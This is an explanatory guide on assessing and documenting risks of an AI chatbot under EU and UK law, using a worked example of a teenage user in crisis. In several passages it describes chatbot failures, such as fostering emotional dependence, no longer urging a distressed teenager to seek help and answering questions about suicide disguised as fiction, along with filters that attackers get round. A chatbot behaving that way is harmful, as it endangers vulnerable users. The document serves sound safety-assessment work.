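A provider can also lower a rating without changing the chatbot, by dividing a risk into smaller ones. The fasting plans are "possible" at one in 5,000. If the provider wrote separate entries for plans requested by teenagers, athletes and people with eating disorders, each at one in 15,000, all three would become "unlikely" and their ratings would fall to medium.

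Risk matrices remain popular because a manager can read one in a minute, and people without statistical training can argue about whether a risk is in the right cell. Most of their faults are easier to spot if the provider writes the estimated numbers and their range next to each rating, and adds up related entries before rating them.

### The Code's formats and Ofcom's levels

Measure 3.4 of the Code of Practice, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, allows the estimate to be a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in numbers, words or both. The Code's examples range from a single word such as "moderate" to a matrix that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

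The signatory must still use state-of-the-art methods of estimation and build a model of the risk from its scenarios. If it rated the risk "moderate", it would need to show how the evidence led to that rating.

Ofcom prescribes four levels, from negligible to high, but asks for more explanation when a provider chooses a low one. According to the law firm Wiggin's *What can we learn*, Ofcom accepts "negligible" only where evidence shows that the harm is impossible or extremely unlikely on the service. A provider that has no data must explain why the lack of data suggests an absence of harm. A low rating given without data is more likely to prompt the kind of check that exposed Temu's underestimate.

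Ofcom also wants the number of users to count towards the impact. If a service with 10,000 weekly UK users had the same corrected failure rate as the example service, the bound would be about five failures a year instead of about 5,400. Each user would face the same danger, but the expected harm to the public would be 1,000 times greater on the larger service. The provider should report both the rate and the total, because the rate alone doesn't show this difference and the total alone can make a small service look safer than it is for the people who use it.

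Wiggin describes a video games company that rated its remaining risk of illegal hate speech as high, despite having moderation and user controls, and won Ofcom's approval for doing so. The company cited the scale of its service and reports about voice chat.

Ofcom expects a service that relies on users' declared ages to estimate cautiously how many children use it. The example service has 800,000 UK users who say they are 13 to 17, and it doesn't check dates of birth. If another 400,000 users in that age group had entered an adult's date of birth, the estimated number of teenagers showing signs of suicidal planning each week would rise from 1,200 to 1,800.

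### Harms without frequencies

There is no figure comparable to the 0.15% for a harm such as a biological attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support a numerical threshold. Assessors can check a cyber risk model against breach reports, but they have no comparable record of attacks for checking a biological one.

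More ordinary tests will not establish how often rare failures occur. Kaur calculates that if a failure occurs less than about once in 70,000 trials, even 100,000 independent trials without a failure would not double the odds that the true rate is half as high. For failures this rare, an assessor has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

A scenario tree breaks an attack into stages and gives each a probability of success, assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose an attack has three stages with chances of 10%, 20% and 50%. The overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%. If help from a model raised the first figure to 40%, the overall chance would be 4%. A stage may offer more than one route. If the second stage had two independent routes, each with a 20% chance, its probability would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. The overall chance would then be 1.8% without the model and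 7.2% with it, so leaving out a route would understate the risk.

Experts usually supply the probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the resulting ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of possible risks. Experts can still make mistakes, but the procedure makes them visible. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

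Tests can still inform the part of the tree that concerns the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts a model's rare failures by estimating, for each test question, the probability p of a harmful answer. It found that the highest values of p rise predictably with the number of questions, because −ln p for the riskiest question follows a power law in that number.

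For instance, the riskiest of 100 questions might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 questions once in 1,000 attempts. If p is the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest question, −ln p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 100,000 questions would get a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts. Testers who used only 1,000 questions would see little sign of this unless they extrapolated.

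When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend heavily on a few high-risk questions, and the researchers assume that real questions come from the same mixture as the test questions. The forecasts don't measure whether someone who received a harmful answer could carry out an attack.

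### Quantitative models of cyber risk

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for researchers to attempt full estimates. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated the expected yearly damage from each by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by low-skilled attackers. No single factor accounted for the increase across all the models.

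Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the risk models, the one for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. In the ransomware model, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human and simulated experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

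Anterola and colleagues estimated how much more damage cybercrime would do if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They started from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year and arrived at an additional $67.9 billion. They chose the main inputs themselves, including how much AI would increase each kind of attack, and left out the help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, the estimate would fall to $30.7 billion.

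### Whether the numbers inform or mislead

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numerical estimates lets experts find where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may mean very different things, but if one expects 100 attackers and the other 10,000, they know what to investigate. Nuclear power and aviation gradually moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment, and the researchers hope AI will do the same.

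The main objection to such figures is that they look more reliable than they are. A reader may remember "$67.9 billion" and forget that the people who calculated it chose the inputs. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and Anterola and colleagues describe theirs as illustrative.

Anterola and colleagues rely instead on the broader conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of damage a year. The conclusion would hold even if worldwide cybercrime cost only $100 billion, the bottom of their range, because the added damage would still be about $13.6 billion. But it would be wrong if they had also overestimated the effect of AI by a factor of 14. That error would be large, but not much larger than the gap between the human experts and the language model in the ransomware study.

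The figures are more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for declaring a model safe. If experts advising the example service's provider put the yearly chance of a successful weapons attack between one in a million and one in a thousand, the midpoint would mean very little. The provider could still see which stage of the tree accounts for most of the disagreement and commission a study of it.

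## Choosing safeguards and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The provider of the example service has estimated that its chatbot fails in up to 103 conversations about suicide each week. It must now decide which safeguards to add and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can test how far a safeguard lowers the risk, but it also needs a rule for when it has done enough. The laws that apply to the service contain several such rules.

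### Crediting a safeguard

An assessor should identify which step of a scenario a safeguard interrupts, and credit it only with the effect that someone has measured on that step. In the scenario of the suicidal 15-year-old, a filter on replies could stop the chatbot from answering her disguised question, but it would not stop the chatbot from agreeing for two hours that nobody else understands her.

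A safeguard that works well against one kind of failure may not work against another. Mock and colleagues tested a prompt about the user's age, which sharply reduced failures on emotional dependence but not failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk. The provider could count such a prompt as a safeguard at step 4 of the scenario, where the girl comes to rely on the chatbot, but would have no grounds for claiming that the prompt helps the chatbot respond to indirect signs of suicide risk.

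The safeguard's effect is hard to measure if the chatbot passed all 3,000 test conversations, because there are no failures to prevent. The provider needs a harder test. Suppose the chatbot fails 40 of 1,000 difficult conversations without the safeguard and 20 of another 1,000 with it. The best estimate is that the safeguard halves failures, but with so few of them, the true reduction could plausibly be from 15% to 70%. The provider is also assuming that the safeguard works as well in ordinary conversations as in difficult ones.

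Two safeguards together may achieve less than their separate results suggest. If each stops 80% of dangerous answers and they fail independently, only 4% get through. If both miss the same questions disguised as fiction, almost 20% do. The provider should therefore test them together.

### Crisis referrals, session limits and filters

The chatbot gives a crisis referral at step 3, when the girl first says she wishes she were dead. The referral costs little, and a test can easily confirm that the number appears. But it prevents harm only if she uses it, and in the scenario she doesn't. The provider could count how many users follow the link, and compare the standard message with an offer to help write a text to a parent. Until it has these figures, it should keep the referral but assume that it prevents no injuries. Repeating the number after every message can do harm, because a user who feels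 brushed off may stop mentioning suicide but keep talking to the chatbot.

A limit on long sessions acts at step 4. California requires a reminder for known minors at least every three hours, but it could reach the girl just as her conversation ended, so a useful limit would have to be shorter. A limit also achieves little if she opens a new chat, so the provider could test a one-hour limit on voice with half of its teenage users and compare their total use at night with the other half's. A hard stop could leave her alone at two in the morning, so the last minutes of a session should go to finding somebody she can contact.

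The reply filter, at step 6, is easier to test, because expert attackers can ask the same disguised questions with the filter on and off. Its main drawback is that it sometimes blocks harmless exchanges. If each of the 10 million weekly UK users sends 25 messages a week, a filter that wrongly blocks one in 10,000 harmless exchanges would block 25,000 a week. Some of the people blocked would be novelists, nurses and parents worried about a child.

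### Age checks

An age check prevents injuries only by switching on the protections for under-18s, so its effect is the share of undeclared teenagers it finds multiplied by the effect of those protections. If the check finds 70% of the 400,000 UK teenagers who may have entered an adult's date of birth, and the protections halve failures, failures in this group fall by 35%.

People disagree about whether 70% is good enough. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body with an interest in stricter checks, warned that services would call 70% "highly effective" and that courts would struggle to disagree if Ofcom could not name a sufficient figure.

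Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) contains evidence from pornography, social media and dating services, but not from chatbots. A sample of 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025. Yet 73% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in a four-week period late that year, compared with 70% before the new duties began. The share of 15- to 17-year-olds visiting the three most popular dating apps stayed at 12%. A provider therefore cannot assume that age checks bring a benefit just because it has installed them. The figures do not prove that the checks are useless, because poor moderation also exposes children to harmful content and some sites had no checks.

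The direct cost is modest. Among the companies Ofcom analysed, the median company's average price was about 6p per check, and no company's average exceeded 30p. Checking 10 million users once would cost about £600,000 at the median price and £3 million at 30p.

The provider could avoid checking everyone's age by predicting it from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced such a system for ChatGPT, which applies extra protections to accounts that probably belong to under-18s. Adults whom it misclassifies can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck in the teenage version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that an account may later lose its adult settings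 if the prediction changes.

If a similar system misclassified 2% of the example service's 8.8 million UK adults as children, 176,000 people would have to choose between a restricted chatbot and handing over more personal data. The system might also miss many children. Ofcom found that some social media services that infer age this way applied child protections to far fewer users than the number of children it estimated were using them. Differences in method may explain part of the gap.

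### The rules for deciding

EU product safety law defines a safe product as one that poses only the minimum risks compatible with its use. The definition does not mention the manufacturer's costs, so an effective safeguard looks compulsory even if it is expensive, as long as it doesn't spoil the chatbot. The provider's best counter-argument is that the definition also refers to "acceptable" risks, which leaves room for judgement about very small risks.

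Under data protection law, a safeguard must itself be necessary and proportionate. A system that reads every conversation for signs of distress processes health data, so the provider must show that nothing less intrusive would work as well. Ofcom reports that the ICO takes this approach to age prediction. A service may use age prediction to find under-13s who have got past a robust age gate, if it can show that this is necessary and proportionate, but not to make up for a weak gate. The example service has a weak gate because it only asks for a date of birth. If a high risk to users' rights remains after safeguards are applied, the provider must consult the regulator, but the processing is not automatically ruled out.

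The Code of Practice uses tiers, which are levels of danger that a signatory defines in advance. Under Measure 4.1, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, each tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present abilities. The signatory then adds a safety margin, which must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of the model's abilities, and safeguards that people get round. Under Measure 4.2, if the risks are unacceptable or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary until the risks are acceptable, and neither measure mentions cost.

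The Online Safety Act requires proportionate measures, and what is proportionate depends partly on the provider's size and capacity. A large company may have to pay for a safeguard that the Act would not require of a small one with the same risk per user. The Act also treats search services differently. Ofcom points out that the Act does not require them to use highly effective age checks, so the example service has no such duty in the UK. Relying on an unchecked date of birth could still count against the service under EU product safety law.

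Britain's workplace safety law has the most developed rule for weighing safety against cost. Companies must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule does not directly govern chatbots' answers under any of the assessment duties, but it is a useful comparison. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains that a company must adopt a safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not.

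The test comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that the case was a personal injury claim and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* points out that the test also conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it can require a safeguard that costs much more than the harm it prevents.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, expresses the rule as a formula. A company may leave out a safeguard if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". The factor is not fixed, but HSE says its nuclear inspectors' starting points are 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public.

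### One safeguard at two failure rates

Suppose the provider could add a second model that reads each whole conversation and intervenes when the chatbot stops urging a distressed user to get help. This safeguard would cost £3 million a year and halve the number of these failures. Suppose also that one failure in 1,000 causes an injury valued at £2 million.

At 103 failures a week, there are 5,356 failures a year and about 5.4 such injuries, valued at £10.7 million. Halving the failures saves about £5.4 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. At 15 failures a week, the safeguard saves only about £0.8 million and costs 3.8 times as much as it saves.

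| Rule | 103 failures a week | 15 failures a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Add the safeguard | Leave it out |
| ALARP with a factor of 2 | Add it | Leave it out |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | Add it | Add it |
| EU product safety | Add it | Probably add it, unless it spoils the service |
| Online Safety Act | Probably add it | Arguable for a large provider |

Data protection law would limit how much the second model could read and store, and the Code's tiers probably wouldn't cover this risk.

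Both columns describe the same chatbot and differ only in their assumptions about the test conversations and the grader. The decision changes at about 58 failures a week under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and at about 29 with a factor of 2. Before arguing about the £3 million, the provider should spend a small part of it finding out how similar its test conversations are. HSE expects this kind of sensitivity analysis, especially from a company that wants to show a safeguard is not worth adding.

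The chance that a failure leads to injury matters just as much. If it were one in 200, the saving at 15 failures a week would be £3.9 million, more than the safeguard's £3 million cost. Savings to the company also count. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for hazardous industries, subtracts them from the cost, so spending £500,000 less on handling complaints would reduce the £3 million to £2.5 million.

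At 15 failures a week, the answer under ALARP depends on whether the risk to the public is low or high. Averaged over all 10 million UK users, 0.78 injuries a year is a risk of about one in 13 million per person. But the people injured would be those in crisis. If the same 15,000 people were in crisis every week, each would face a risk of about one in 19,000 a year, and if they were different people every week, about one in a million. The provider should not use the average across all users to justify a factor of 2, because most of them never discuss suicide with the chatbot.

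HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for accepting a risk, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. There is little established good practice for chatbots so far, so the analysis matters more than it would for a ladder or a boiler.

### Putting a price on an injury

The £2 million in the example is roughly the official value of preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 and an average non-fatal one at £10,000. An injury that keeps somebody off work for a week or more is valued at £45,600. If the one-in-1,000 figure referred to such injuries, the saving at 103 failures a week would fall from £5.4 million to about £120,000.

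OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* defines the value of preventing a death by what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, not as the price of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

One objection is that these values rest on little evidence. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, found that the UK government's recommended value came from a very small survey in the 1990s. The OECD reports that New Zealand's transport agency raised its figure from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million between 2022 and 2023. A similar rise in the UK would increase the saving at 15 failures a week to about £1.95 million, and the safeguard would then be justified at a factor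 of 2.

The provider must decide whether to pay for the safeguard even if, as a deeper objection holds, it is wrong to weigh a child's life against a company's computing bill. At 15 failures a week, leaving it out means deciding not to spend about £7.7 million for each death prevented. The UK government's appraisal guidance, *Managing risks to the public*, argues that using explicit values makes such decisions more consistent and transparent.

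Prices apply to small risks spread over many unknown people, so they can help a provider decide whether to build a second model, but they don't justify ignoring a girl who has just told the chatbot that she wants to die.

### Harm to some users, benefit to others

A chatbot's memory feature might comfort a hundred lonely teenagers and lead one to rely on the chatbot instead of her mother. A provider that subtracted the harm from the benefits could call the feature a success. But the girl gains nothing from the others' comfort and never agreed to take a risk for them. Removing the feature, though, would take something useful from a hundred people who did not agree to that either.

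Offsetting harms against benefits is easiest to defend when a safeguard both prevents and causes the same kind of harm. It is much harder to defend when the two differ in kind, as with injuries to children and quicker homework. If a stricter filter prevented ten suicide attempts a year but led to four by cutting people off, the provider would have to count all of them. It should report the two numbers separately, because a net figure of six would obscure the people the filter harmed, whom a better design might protect.

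ISO 14971 sensibly puts further controls before any weighing of benefits. For the example service, the provider would first try a memory feature that stores a teenager's homework topics but not what she confides.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have long had to write them. The writer starts with one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. A safety case has to explain why the service is acceptable given its hazards, which a risk assessment can list and rate without giving that explanation.

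For the example service, the main claim might be that users aged 13 to 17 can safely use voice for up to an hour at a time, with the current model, system prompt and filters:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot keeps urging a distressed teenager to get help, even after she refuses | Simulated conversations, with a sample graded by clinicians | Real teenagers may persist for longer |
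| The filter stops answers to disguised questions about suicide | Expert attackers, with the filter on and off | People find new disguises |
| The one-hour limit does not leave anyone in crisis without support | Graded endings of test sessions | She may move to another company's chatbot |
| Under-18 protections reach the under-18s | Users' declared dates of birth | Up to 400,000 teenagers may have entered an adult's date |

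The claim about age fails, so the main claim fails too. The provider could add an age check, or apply the protections to every account it can't confirm belongs to an adult. It could also narrow the main claim to teenagers who gave their real age, but that would leave the other teenagers in the same danger.

A known weakness of the method is that people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, in which 14 people died, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. The provider could ask a separate team to write the strongest case against launch and have the person who approves the launch read both cases.

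Signatories to the Code already have to write something similar, because Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies set their acceptance levels in safety frameworks, which the Code requires signatories to review at least once a year. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that tests AI models, includes such a level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer would then need strong protection against theft of the model and would have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to its advanced hacking abilities.

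A developer could add a safety margin by treating the tier as reached at four hours, in case better tools improve the model after testing. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient.

A tier of this kind states which safeguards a given ability calls for, but not how many successful attacks, injuries or deaths would be acceptable once those safeguards are in place. Critics object that companies decide both themselves. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomes the requirement to set tiers in advance but argues that regulators should eventually set explicit limits, as they do in aviation, where the US limit for catastrophic aircraft accidents is less than one per billion flight hours. According to the article, Anthropic's framework did not address manipulation and Meta's did not address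 loss of control when the Code appeared, so companies had also been choosing which risks to limit.

If the example service's UK users each spent an hour a week with the chatbot, they would use it for 520 million hours a year. The aviation limit would then allow about one catastrophe every two years, whereas the example's 103 failures a week imply up to five deaths a year. The comparison is rough, since one air crash can kill hundreds of people, but a regulator could set a limit of this kind and a provider could try to meet it.

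The companies' best defence is that nobody yet knows how to set such a figure for every risk, as AI Frontiers accepts. This defence is good for biological weapons, where the evidence is thin, but weaker for conversations about suicide, which happen thousands of times a week. A regulator could set a maximum rate of dangerous answers to disguised questions from teenagers, and specify the test, without waiting for agreement on a figure for biological weapons.

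## Writing the assessment down, approving it and keeping it current

The provider of the example service now has to write down its scenarios, test results, estimates and choice of safeguards so that someone who was not involved can follow the reasoning from each scenario to the decision.

Ofcom's *Record-Keeping and Review Guidance* (2026) asks providers to write the record in simple, clear language while they carry out the assessment. Reasons written months later tend to fit what the company did, regardless of what it knew at the time. Section 34 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires search services to record "all aspects" of every assessment, including how they carried it out.

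### A contents list for all the laws

The file below would cover the main EU and UK duties. "Code" means the Code of Practice, and OSA the Online Safety Act.

| Part | What it must say | Who requires it | Sign that it is inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | What the provider is releasing and to whom, who decided, and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Code; OSA | It names a committee but no person |
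| 2. Laws that apply | Which duties cover the service, and which the provider believes do not | Nobody directly, but later parts depend on it | It relies on a disputed exemption without mentioning the dispute |
| 3. Service and users | The exact model, system prompt, memory, search, filters and age rules, and who really uses them | All | It describes a model that the provider has since replaced |
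| 4. Harms | Scenarios for each harm, including harm to non-users, and the reasons for dropping any | All | The list covers only what the terms of service forbid |
| 5. Use of data | Why the service needs each kind of personal data and how long it keeps it | GDPR | "Improving our services" is the only purpose |
| 6. Evidence | Tests, logs, complaints and incidents, with dates, versions and sample sizes | All | It gives scores but not the number of conversations |
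| 7. Contrary evidence | Results and opinions that suggest a higher risk, and the provider's answer to them | Code; implied by "diligently" in the DSA | The part is empty |
| 8. Estimates and uncertainty | The likelihood and severity of each harm, as a range, with the assumptions that matter most | Code; GDPR; OSA | Every rating is a single word |
| 9. Safeguards | The step each one interrupts, its measured effect and its limits | All | It doesn't show how often a safeguard fails |
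| 10. Rejected alternatives | Safeguards the provider considered and left out, with reasons | OSA, for measures that Ofcom recommends | The only reason is "not proportionate" |
| 11. Acceptance and challenge | The remaining risk against limits set in advance, a conclusion for each law, and any objections | Code; GDPR; product safety | The provider set the limit after seeing the results |
| 12. Review | What would reopen the assessment, who watches for it, and a log of changes | Code; OSA; GDPR | It promises "regular review" without dates |

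A provider has most reason to leave out parts 7 and 10. The Code makes selective reporting harder by requiring signatories to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding a systemic risk, along with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Under the Online Safety Act, a provider that departs from one of Ofcom's recommended measures must record what it did instead, how that meets the duty, and how it took account of free expression and privacy.

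The warning sign in part 4 comes from Ofcom's review of 104 risk assessments. Katten's *New Year, New Risk Assessment* reports that many providers lacked evidence on harms their own rules did not mention, such as coercive behaviour and foreign interference.

### A completed entry

This invented entry covers UK users and uses the calculations from earlier sections.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A 15-year-old girl confides in the chatbot by voice for three hours at night. It stops urging her to get help, she decides not to wake her mother, and it answers a disguised question about suicide. |
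| People exposed | Up to 1,800 users aged 13 to 17 a week show signs of suicidal planning. This includes teenagers who entered an adult's date of birth. |
| Evidence | The chatbot passed 3,000 typed test conversations. After correction for similar scenarios and missed failures, up to 0.69% could still fail. |
| Contrary evidence | In 7 of 300 three-hour voice conversations with a month of memories, it stopped urging her to get help. |
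| Likelihood | Up to 12 failures a week, if each exposed user has one typed conversation. |
| Severity | Level 4 of 4: permanent disability or death. |
| Harm before new safeguards | Up to 3 such cases a year if one failure in 200 leads to one. Clinicians' estimates of that share run from one in 2,000 to one in 20, which gives 0.3 to 32 cases. |
| Safeguards | For every account not confirmed as an adult's: a one-hour voice limit, with the last ten minutes spent finding somebody to contact, and a memory that stores only homework topics. For all users: a second model that reads whole conversations and steps in. |
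| Measured effect | The second model halved failures in difficult typed tests (plausible range 15% to 70%). Nobody has yet measured the effect of the voice limit. |
| Rejected alternatives | Ending the chat when she mentions death, which could leave her alone. Repeating the crisis number after every message, which could stop her from mentioning suicide. |
| Residual risk | Up to 6 failures a week and 1.6 cases a year (range 0.2 to 16), not counting voice. |
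| Objection | The chief risk officer wanted no voice at all for under-18s until the provider had tested one-hour sessions. |
| Decision | Release typed chat with these safeguards. Withhold voice from unconfirmed accounts until 300 one-hour tests are complete. The long voice tests exceeded the limit of three failures set beforehand, and the provider found no further safeguard for typed chat that reduced failures without cutting off people in crisis. |
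| Responsible person and approver | Head of teenage safety; chief executive, 20 November (the real entry would give both names). |
| Reopen if | The model, memory or voice limit changes, one dangerous answer gets past the filter, or the number of exposed teenagers doubles. |

A regulator might still reject a range that reaches 16 deaths or permanent disabilities a year. But it could see that the medical estimate accounts for most of the range, and that the provider changed its plan because of a test result. The objection also changed the plan, since the safeguards row still describes a one-hour voice limit that won't apply to any teenager until the tests are complete.

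### Where one document is not enough

The provider can use the same evidence for all five laws but must reach a separate conclusion under each. The product safety file covers whether consumers are safe, while the DPIA must also consider other people, such as a classmate whose secrets the girl repeats to the chatbot. Having a second model read her conversations is a safeguard under the Online Safety Act, but it also intrudes further on privacy, which matters under the GDPR.

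The assessments also have different deadlines and readers. If the provider adds a memory feature in March, it can't wait until its yearly DSA assessment in December to finish the DPIA. The AI Office needs details of how the provider protects its model against theft, but publishing them in a DSA report would be dangerous.

The provider could therefore keep one shared file of scenarios, tests and estimates, and use it to write a short document for each law. Each document would state its own conclusion, date and approver, and give the version of the shared file it relies on. If the number of failures in the shared file later changed from 12 to 30, a reader could tell from the version number that a DPIA still citing 12 was out of date.

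### Who signs and who objects

Ofcom expects the record to name the person responsible for the assessment and to identify who completed it and who approved it. According to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, 69 of the 104 records Ofcom reviewed did not name a responsible person. A person named as responsible has a reason to read the assessment, and a provider without one may repeat Snap's mistake of carrying a wrong rating through four versions.

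The Code separates the people who build the product from those who check it. A signatory can meet its rules by making a board committee responsible for overseeing risk and executives such as the head of product responsible for managing it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process but must not run research or product development. An internal auditor reports to the board on whether the process works.

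Under the GDPR, the controller must also seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. The officer only advises, so the file should show what the officer said and why the decision-maker agreed or disagreed. It should do the same for the team that wrote the case against launch.

### What auditors check and have found

Under the DSA, independent auditors check the provider's compliance every year, including its risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) allows three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who cannot check something must explain why. The provider then uses an audit implementation report to answer any recommendations, as the European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* explains.

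Almost every service has failed its audit overall. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 services in the first round, in 2024, and only Wikipedia's audit report had no negative conclusions. In the 2025 round, 19 services received negative opinions, Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments.

The results for individual duties look much better. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The overall results can still be poor because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If each service were audited on 30 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, about 84% of services would get a negative overall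 opinion. The conclusion on Article 34, which covers the risk assessment, is therefore more useful here than the overall opinion.

Even that conclusion depends on the benchmark the auditor used, and the provider proposes the benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the disclosure of these benchmarks as one of the few useful features of the first reports. If the example service's provider defined diligence as running 3,000 test conversations a year, an auditor could confirm the number without noticing that the conversations were ten variants of each of 300 scenarios. Auditors can comment on a poor benchmark, and a good auditor would do so.

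### The Model Report

Under the Code, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. Besides the description of the model and the case for accepting its risks, the report must contain:

- how the signatory decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- a comparison of each risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
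- the limitations of each safeguard;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none;
- how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office can use the plans for the next six months to ask about a new ability before the model has it. A signatory that has already sent an interim version of the full report, with its reasons for proceeding, may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. During those three weeks, the public could be using a model whose test results the AI Office has not seen.

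### What reopens the assessment

| Event | What to reconsider first | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Evidence, estimates and safeguards | Before release, if the change is significant (OSA), is likely to have a critical impact (DSA) or undermines the reasons for accepting the risk (Code) |
| A memory feature | Use of data and scenarios involving long relationships | Before the new processing starts, if it is likely to create a high risk (GDPR); before launch under the tests above |
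| A younger audience | Users, severity and age rules | Before the provider lowers the minimum age; within a reasonable time if it discovers that more children are using the service (Code) |
| A death or serious injury | The scenario and the safeguard that failed | First report within 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health (Code); without undue delay (product safety) |
| A leak of conversations | Security and storage periods | Usually 72 hours to tell the data protection authority (GDPR); 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (Code) |
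| No particular event | Everything | Yearly (DSA and Ofcom); every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions such as an unchanged model (Code) |

The Code's incident deadlines run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

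Removing a feature can count as a significant change too. If the provider dropped the ten minutes spent finding somebody for the girl to contact, the one-hour limit would become more dangerous. An assessment can also become outdated even when the chatbot hasn't changed. Ofcom's June 2026 guidance increased the kinds of priority illegal content from 17 to 18, so an older assessment would lack a rating for one of them. Wiggin's *Risk Assessments* quotes Ofcom as saying that providers must also update their assessments if Ofcom significantly changes its own assessment of risks.

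### How to comply with monthly updates

The laws do not require a full assessment for every change, but a provider that updates its chatbot every month needs a reliable way to tell which changes matter. It could sort them before release:

1. A change that cannot affect answers, users or data, such as a new font, needs only a line in the log.
2. A change that might affect an entry, such as a revised system prompt, needs new tests for that entry.
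3. A change that meets one of the "reopen if" conditions waits until the full assessment is complete.

The provider could release small fixes monthly and save new abilities for two or three larger releases a year. If an urgent fix is needed after an incident, the provider can restrict the affected feature at once and assess the permanent repair afterwards.

Small changes can add up. Suppose each monthly update raises the number of failures by 5%. In a test of 1,000 difficult conversations, 20 failures would become 21, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After 12 updates there would be about 36. The provider should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, not only with last month's.

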